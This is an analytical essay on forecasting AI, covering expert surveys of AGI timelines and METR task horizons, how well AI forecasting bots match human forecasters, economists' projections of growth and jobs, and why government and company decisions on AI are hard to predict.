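| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The medians of the first two answers are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the median of the panelists' own overall probabilities is 15%, and the average is 24%. Multiplying the medians would give the exact overall median if the panelists most confident that AGI will come also expected it soonest, because the same panelist would then be the median for both answers and for their product. That pattern is plausible, so 20% is probably not far off. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panelist's answers and publishing the median of the results.

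### How much of the gap is definition

LEAP's requirements lead to a later date than a forecast of automated AI research would, because AGI would be delayed if AI failed at more than a tenth of the tasks in even one profession. A footnote in the institute's summary defines the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks rather than reaching the 90th percentile in every occupation.

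Suppose these requirements add five years. That would move the AI Futures Project's 2027 to 2032, still 25 years before the panel's overall median.

Another Wave 8 question depends very little on definitions, because it is about METR's task horizon, which the AI Futures Project also forecasts. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030. For the horizon to take that long, its doubling time would have to lengthen to between 2.5 and 3.25 years as soon as 2026 ended. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

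Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and others may not have checked one answer against the other. The two medians may also come from different people. In any case, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in April that the horizon doubled every four to four and a half months, so much of the gap comes from disagreement about speed. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what the panel expected for December.

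The panel's other near-term forecasts have also tended to be too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to take until the end of 2030 to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, though it is hard to say by how much, because people can underestimate test scores and still be right that such scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do most jobs.

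### The dispute over three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cancer cures. The moderate scenario falls between them. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

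Critics objected that panelists had to choose among these three scenarios. They said that someone who expected AI to fall well short of the slow scenario had no way to say so, and that calling an ambitious list of abilities "slow" might make the other two scenarios seem more reasonable. The institute replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and it agreed to add that qualification to its results. It also said that a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, and that some respondents had instead complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

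One critic put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. The programming part of that judgement now looks too skeptical, because METR measured a 50% time horizon of about a work week in November 2026, at least on tidy tasks. That result doesn't tell us whether the critic was right about household robots. The objection to the labels still has some merit, because panelists respond to the word "slow" as well as to the list of abilities.

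The more serious objection was that panelists had not given probabilities at all. They had been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be ambiguous, and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 25%. So should a forecaster who sees a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Yet the first is sure that rapid progress will not be the majority view, while the second gives that a 25% chance.

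Even a forecaster with a clear probability in mind has to convert it. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will recognise it if it happens and 10% will report it if it does not. The expected share is:

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%

LEAP scores the answer by squared error, so the best response is 26%. If it used absolute error, the best response would be 10%. Few people work this out during a survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

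The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its paper to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question's design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the answers and pay for accuracy. It added that the question makes stubborn panelists think about what their peers will conclude, and that it was one of 18 questions, with other evidence supporting the paper's main findings.

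These are good reasons to ask about votes, but a share of votes is still not a probability. The later AGI question avoids this problem because its answer is the probability that more than half the panel will agree. For the 2030 scenarios, the institute could ask each panelist for a personal probability and a predicted vote, and score only the predicted vote.

### Combining answers and reading the spread

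LEAP usually reports the median answer, which a few extreme views can't shift much. When the answers have to add up to 100%, as with the three scenarios, it reports the average. To show the full range of opinion, Murphy and colleagues also fit a curve to each expert's three numbers and average the curves into a pooled distribution. An outcome gets a high probability in this distribution only if many experts consider it likely.

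The variance of the pooled distribution (its standard deviation squared) has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central estimates

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100, and the variance between the two estimates is also 100, so uncertainty and disagreement contribute equally to the pooled variance of 200. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14 points.

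The split was almost as even in LEAP's real forecasts. Across the questions where it could be calculated, 49% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. A policymaker who relied on one typical expert's range would therefore see only about 70% of the panel's spread (the square root of 0.49). The balance changes with the question. For the share of work hours that involve generative AI, personal uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so disagreement made up a larger share at the longer lead time.

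A median forecast can hide a split among experts. In the first waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The median forecast for drugs discovered with AI was that they would bring in 25% of the revenue from newly approved US medicines in 2040, but the top quarter of experts expected them to bring in most of it and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. A health ministry that planned for the median would be preparing for an outcome that many of the experts do not expect.

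Averaging can also make a group too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces should be at about 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving odds of 49 to 9. Statisticians sometimes correct for this by pushing averages away from 50%. If both forecasters had read the same report, however, 70% would be right, so the adjustment is risky in AI forecasting, where so many people rely on METR's graphs.

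### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecasting system, or bot, usually consists of one or more language models and a program that organises their research. The system built by the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

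The forecasting platform Metaculus reviewed what makes bots accurate in *AI forecasting in 2026*, published in May. The choice of model mattered most, but a good program around it was worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves. Another improvement came from correcting the final probabilities with a formula fitted to past results:

new odds = *a* × (old odds)^*b*

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and one of 30% becomes 22%. This helps a bot whose forecasts are usually too close to 50%, and a value of *b* below 1 would help one whose forecasts are usually too far from it. On yes-or-no questions, the correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016.

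Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of its strongest human forecasters, called Pros. Both teams answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
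| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, over 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Neither result proves that the teams are equal, but together they make it very unlikely that people still have anything like their 2025 lead.

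Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The combined forecast of the top ten bots scored −0.26, but the combined forecast of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made it less accurate. A human panel could also become less accurate if it adds people who know less.

Results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, are similar. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still led the best model by a modest margin in October 2025. By July 2026, four systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for two systems from xAI and one from Google DeepMind.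 The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts for the difference in questions. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, disputes this comparison in *Not So Fast*.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and competitors receive the current market price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, no competitor had clearly beaten those prices and forecasts. A bot can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the crowd, but someone forecasting the early 2030s will seldom find an active market to copy.

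*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Because three separate comparisons agree, near-parity with human forecasters on short-range questions is well established.

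### Ten-year and conditional questions

Metaculus's spring questions covered topics such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, and all of them had answers within a few months. In its standard instructions, Metaculus told bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a question that closes in April but much weaker for one about AI in 2032. A bot's ability to search the news more thoroughly than any person is also less useful when the events that will decide the answer have not begun.

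Researchers can't reliably test AI systems on ten-year questions from the past, because the answers can leak. Text from 2026 covers what happened between 2016 and 2026, and telling a model trained on it to ignore those events does not work well. Even when the answer is not in the training data, a search may turn up an article written after the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several such leaks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, and warn against extrapolating from test results to real-world forecasting. Avoiding leaks would require either waiting ten years or using a model trained only on old text, which would probably be much weaker than current models.

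LEAP's panel answers both short-range and long-range questions. Its organisers plan to identify the people who were most accurate over a year or two and compare their long-range views with everyone else's. The same method would work for bots. However, during a period of fast progress, anyone who is always optimistic about AI will look skilled. To separate skill from optimism, the organisers would have to check whether the same people also did well on questions where progress was slower than expected.

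Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how many serious AI accidents to expect if a licensing law passes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the institute tested bots on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think bots still trail top superforecasters, and they are building a benchmark to measure the gap.

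A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. In this invented example, a serious accident by 2028 makes a licensing law in 2029 more likely, and also indicates that more accidents are coming:

| Situation by 2028 | Probability | Law passes | Later accident without the law | Later accident with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 30% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| No serious accident | 70% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

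The law cuts the risk by ten percentage points in both situations. But the overall chance of a later accident is 33% if the law passes and 23% if it does not, because the law mostly passes in the more dangerous situation. Someone who mistook these conditional forecasts for the law's effects would wrongly conclude that licensing causes accidents.

The remedy is to compare cases that differ only in the law, which requires a separate forecast for every combination of other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No panel would answer that many questions, but a bot could do so at modest cost. However, nobody can check the answers against history, because each law passes or fails only once.

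The institute therefore plans to use Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to find the true probabilities, then change one decision and measure its effect. This should let them measure how much less accurate bots are at conditional and causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experiment won't test how well bots would do in a world whose rules can change, which is the harder part of forecasting AI policy.

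AI progress is another weak spot. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and counts among their misses a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts doubt that this record reveals a real flaw in the forecasters' methods. Their doubt is partly reasonable, because questions about AI tend to resolve in the same direction, so many misses may come from one mistaken belief about the speed of progress. Bots could have picked up that belief from the human forecasts they read, so a forecaster who asks both people and bots about 2032 may get the same mistake from both.

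## Forecasting growth, jobs and daily life

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave its economic effects uncertain. Economists' projections range from almost no effect on growth to growth of 30% a year. Most of that range comes from a few assumptions about what happens after AI gains an ability.

### From an ability to its effects

A forecast of social conditions has to get through five steps:

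1. Which tasks AI can do. Most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with others that it can't.
2. Which of those tasks are worth automating. AI has to cost less than a worker even after the firm has paid for checking, mistakes and new software.
3. How fast firms adopt it. They may have to redesign the work, retrain staff and wait for old contracts to run out.
4. What stays scarce. If AI draws up building plans in minutes, the supply of builders and land will limit how many houses go up.
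5. Who gains. The savings can go to customers as lower prices, to owners as profits or to the remaining workers as higher pay.

Economists often compress the first two steps into one multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates how much language models will add to US productivity over ten years:

share of tasks AI can automate × productivity gain on those tasks × labour's share of costs

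The three inputs are 19.9%, 175.1% and 57%, which multiply to about 20%. The 175.1% figure comes from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8% cut in task time.

This shortcut works for small gains but exaggerates large ones. Someone who becomes 175% more productive at a task finishes it in 36% of the time, which saves 64%. Using 64% in the formula instead of 175% cuts the result from 20% to about 7%. If only a quarter of the automatable tasks are worth automating, the result falls below 2%. The formula also leaves out how long adoption takes and what stays scarce.

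### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the outcomes directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for experience and location.

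Respondents gave an all-things-considered forecast for each outcome, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The slow and rapid scenarios closely resemble LEAP's. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells with the help of human assistants, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

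The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in US GDP, adjusted for inflation.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Economists and AI experts combined | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
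| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The widely quoted 4% for rapid progress is the combined figure for the late 2040s. Economists alone expected 3.5%, well below the AI experts' 5.3%.

An economy that grows 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% is about 21% larger after 20 years, because it reaches 1.99 times its original size (1.035²⁰) rather than 1.64 times (1.025²⁰). Using the economists' forecasts for the whole period to 2050, Karger and colleagues calculate a US GDP of $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion otherwise, a difference of 25%.

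Still, growth of 3.5% has precedent. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, though its population was also growing faster then. The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected growth to stay near its recent average of 2.4%. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. The economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, falling immigration, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

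### Jobs, pay and wealth

The economists' other median forecasts describe larger changes, especially by 2050:

| Measure (US) | Recent value | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% (2025) | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of business output | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
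| Median household income, 2023 dollars | $80,610 (2023) | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
| AI's share of electricity use | 1% (2024) | 4.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 15.0% |

Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work. To estimate how much of the fall is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expected a participation rate of 59.2% in 2050. The gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults. They round this to 10 million lost jobs.

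That estimate depends on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes independent projections for the US Congress, expects participation of about 62% in 2050. The economists' 55% would mean about 19 million fewer people in the labour force than the CBO's figure. The economists evidently expected participation to fall a good deal even without much effect from AI.

The median also leaves out a serious risk. The median economist's 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. When the researchers pooled all the economists' forecasts, the result was about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45%, a level at which tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

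Economists expected little change in unemployment, with a rate of 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push it to between 10% and 20% within five years. A forecaster who watches only the unemployment rate could miss much of the damage, because people who give up looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed.

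Economists expected jobs in personal care, personal services and health to grow by 2030, and jobs for clerks, machine operators and assemblers to decline. Their ranking of occupations hardly changed when they assumed rapid AI progress. The ranking also showed no relationship with a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to language models, so the economists were evidently considering many other factors.

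Most of the extra output in the rapid scenario would not reach the typical household. GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the all-things-considered forecast, but median household income would be about 7% higher ($100,000 compared with $93,175). AI experts forecast faster growth than economists did but a lower median income, $95,000. They also expected workers' share of output to fall to 40%.

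Economists and the public mostly disagreed about the remedies. A job guarantee appealed to 57% of the public but only 14% of economists, though economists thought it would raise labour force participation more than any other policy in the survey. Economists most favoured retraining, which 72% supported. They expected it to raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point with rapid progress.

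### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the forecasts into four parts and found that most of the disagreement was about AI's effects rather than its pace. For this analysis they merged the slow and moderate scenarios, leaving only two, rapid progress and anything slower.

| Source of variance | GDP growth by 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
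| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The second and fourth rows measure disagreement. For growth, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about which level AI will reach. The first row accounts for the largest share of the variance, because individual economists were very unsure of their own forecasts.

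The raw answers show why the figure in the last row is so small. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 7% and 20%. Rapid progress added about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. But when they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

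The result would be very different for people who expect capable AI to transform the economy. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect growth of 2% to 2.4% otherwise. In this example, 89% of the variance comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Cunningham's view that people mainly disagree about AI itself could therefore be right for a group with more people who expect explosive growth, even though it looks wrong for these economists.

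Each scenario also combines office work, research and robotics, and the rapid one has no upper limit, so two economists could both assume "rapid progress" but imagine very different capabilities. That difference would appear in the decomposition as disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

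### Why models give such different answers

Formal models differ from one another far more than the survey medians do. The table compares the extra output or productivity that several of them imply after about ten years. The figures in the first and third rows come from compounding annual rates in the survey paper's literature review. The comparison is rough because the models measure slightly different things.

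| Projection | Extra output or productivity after about ten years |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu (2024) | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5% |
| OECD, for countries highly exposed to AI (2025) | 4% to 14% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% |

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, projects that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He argues that most tasks now exposed to AI are worth little or are ones AI cannot yet do reliably. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the total gain to reach only 3.7% by 2075. The OECD's range for the gain is equivalent to 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

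Models of explosive growth give much higher figures. If AI can automate both production and research, higher output pays for more machines and more AI researchers, which raise output again. Growth then keeps speeding up until some input runs short. In 2021, Davidson discussed growth of about 30% a year, which would make an economy almost 14 times as large in ten years. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. In a model by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

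*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to different expectations about AGI, which AI researchers anticipate and most economists do not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the economists in the survey forecast only 3.5% growth even when told to assume AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical work.

What separates the models more cleanly is whether people remain necessary for part of the work. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI does a share *s* of the work at almost no cost. If all workers move to the remaining tasks, output can grow at most to

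1 ÷ (1 − s)

times its original level.

| Share of work automated | Maximum output | Extra growth per year if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |
| 100% | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

Real economies are more flexible than this, since customers can switch to the things that AI makes cheap. But the example shows why two reasonable people with similar views about AI can make very different forecasts of output, if one expects AI to take over 90% of work and the other expects 99%. Models of explosive growth assume that AI can also take over the last few percent, including research and building machines.

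### Official projections and the evidence so far

Government forecasters have begun to include AI, but only as a small adjustment. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average economic growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. In its main report, CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth, while an ageing population slows labour supply growth. Third Way, a US think tank, puts the AI adjustment at an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Over a decade, this adds up to the 1% of extra output that Fortune (2026) reports from the same projections.

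Other official forecasts are similar. The survey paper compares the economists' 2.5% growth forecast for 2025–29 with nine outside forecasts. Eight of them, including those from the IMF, the Federal Reserve and the OECD, were between 1.9% and 2.1%, while the White House budget office's was 2.8%. In May 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett forecast growth of 5% in 2027. *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026) reports that by August growth was following the average forecast from an April survey of economists. There was no sign of the acceleration Hassett expects, though that doesn't refute a forecast for 2027.

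US output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. An analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the faster growth to the pandemic rather than to AI. Firms held on to workers they didn't need and later let them go, which raised output per worker without any new technology. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the analysis, reports that productivity rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026 after a correction for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. It also reports that none of six measures of AI use helped to explain which industries had improved.

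Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Its effects on productivity look small so far, and the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. One US study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. A third study found that employment in highly exposed US industries had lagged but wages had not fallen. AI may be starting to affect young workers, or something else may have affected the same occupations at the same time.

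We can't tell from this evidence whether AI's eventual effect will be small or merely late, because both would look the same at this stage. The data also lag behind the technology. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and the models of late 2026 can do much longer tasks.

Small errors in these projections can change deficit forecasts by large sums. According to Huxiu, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth, the size of CBO's whole adjustment for AI, alters US federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. Bove (2026) gives a more hopeful estimate in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, but warns that longer lives, a shrinking workforce and an AI arms race could cancel some of the savings.

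### Working hours, electricity and companionship

Forecasts of AI use can be easier to check than forecasts of growth, because fewer other things affect use. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. The economists expected about 10% in 2030, while LEAP's experts, who answered earlier, expected 18%.

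Hours of use give a rough check on forecasts of productivity. Economists expected AI to assist 24.2% of hours in 2030 with rapid progress, 14.1 percentage points more than in their all-things-considered forecast. If AI makes each of those extra hours 30% more productive (an invented figure), total productivity rises by about 4.2%, or a little over 0.8% a year for five years. The economists forecast 1.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, so they must have expected AI to help more than this in each hour, or to do some work without any human hours. The measure misses work of the second kind, because an agent working alone adds nothing to the count of assisted hours.

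The electricity forecast looks low. A rise from 1% of US consumption in 2024 to 4% in 2030 requires AI's share to grow about 26% a year, and even the 7.4% expected with rapid progress requires only 40%. The power demand of frontier AI has been roughly doubling every year. Total AI use can't grow that fast through 2030, because it would then need most of the country's electricity. But in early 2025 Epoch AI thought a share of around 10% by 2030 was possible, and economists who expect less should be able to explain what will slow construction.

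Karger and colleagues did not ask about AI companionship, which could change daily life a great deal without much effect on GDP. Their closest question was about life satisfaction, which Americans rated at 6.7 out of 10. Economists expected it to stay between 6.5 and 6.7 in every scenario, including those in which millions of people leave work. Adoption lags in industry are a poor guide to how fast AI companionship will spread, because a factory that switched to electric motors had to rearrange its machines, while someone who wants to confide in a chatbot needs only a phone. Forecasters should therefore expect private uses of AI to spread faster than business uses, and look for surveys of how often people use it and how they feel.

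### Whether the rapid scenario was too mild

Some forecasters now expect AI to be more powerful than in the survey's rapid scenario, or to arrive much sooner. Lifland and colleagues think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028, about three years ahead of the scenario's date. One superforecaster who took part in the survey and writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast US economic growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That would make the economy about 260 times as large in 20 years, while growth of 3.5% a year would double it.

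The scenario describes advanced abilities, including AI that can surpass the best human workers, research that takes days instead of years, and robots that can do every factory task. It is more demanding than TED-AI on physical work, because TED-AI covers only mental work. Its main gap is that it stops at the end of 2030. AI with those abilities could spend the next 20 years building robots and designing better AI, and respondents had to decide for themselves how far that would go.

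Giving rapid progress a higher probability would not by itself change the economists' growth forecast much. For 2045–49, their median forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probability they gave each scenario produces a forecast of about 2.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, with 40% for moderate and 10% for slow, increases it to about 3.1%. Critics who think the forecast is badly wrong therefore have to dispute the 3.5% estimate for the rapid scenario.

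The usual defence of that figure is that adoption takes a long time. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the probability in the original sample, but the economists' growth forecasts were similar. Perhaps they concluded that better AI would not speed up adoption much. They may also have kept their forecasts too close to historical values, as Karger and colleagues themselves suggest, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question.

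Adoption lags explain a modest growth forecast for 2030 much better than one for 2050. If firms need 15 years to make good use of the AI of 2030, growth should be far higher in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s, yet the economists' median for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The later figure may be right, but defending it requires assuming that something stays scarce for decades, such as energy, land or work that only people can do, or that a disaster holds the economy back.

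The median economist's 80% range for growth under rapid AI progress, 1.2% to 5.5% a year in 2025–29, is a sensible starting point for 2032, with a somewhat higher upper end. Even if AI surpassed top experts in 2027, firms would have only about five years to reorganise around it by 2032, and power plants and robot factories take years to build. Very fast growth is possible, because AI might speed up its own adoption by rewriting old software and training staff, which no earlier technology could do. But that would require adoption many times faster than that of electricity or computers.

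## Forecasting what governments and companies will do

Any growth forecast for 2032 assumes something about power-plant permits, taxes and AI law. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. These assumptions are forecasts too, and forecasters have much less evidence for them than for forecasts of computing power or test scores.

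### Few precedents and few decision-makers

No government has ever had to decide whether a company may build AI that takes over AI research. The nearest precedent for a voluntary slowdown is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The letter collected over 25,000 signatures within five weeks, but no leading company paused.

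Policy also tends to change suddenly after a shock. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), more than 70% of the foreign policy experts asked about the world in 2035 thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, forecasting policy depends on forecasting accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these gives overall chances of roughly 16% and 31%. But smaller events may be enough, since governments acted several times in 2026 without any disaster on that scale.

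A handful of people make many of the decisions in governments and companies, which makes those decisions hard to forecast. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models. It threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (ExoBrain, 2026). The dispute could have ended differently if one or two people had changed their minds. GDP growth is easier to forecast because it averages over millions of decisions.

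Even a company's own past behaviour can be a weak guide to what it will do next. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2018 after hundreds of employees protested, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that employees' power had since waned.

### Forecasts that change what people do

A self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely because people act on it. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a forecast that China will race to build superintelligence might persuade US officials to speed up, which would give Chinese officials a reason to race.

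A self-defeating forecast makes its outcome less likely. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027 and also urged an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice, the forecast would look wrong even if it had been right about what would have happened without a pause.

Making the forecast conditional on no slowdown solves part of the problem, but the condition must then be defined as carefully as the event. In August, Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. In November the condition was the looser "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose several companies each hold back a model for a few weeks in 2027, and no superhuman researcher arrives. The August condition would have failed, so nobody could mark that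 forecast wrong, while under the November wording people would argue about whether the delays were substantial.

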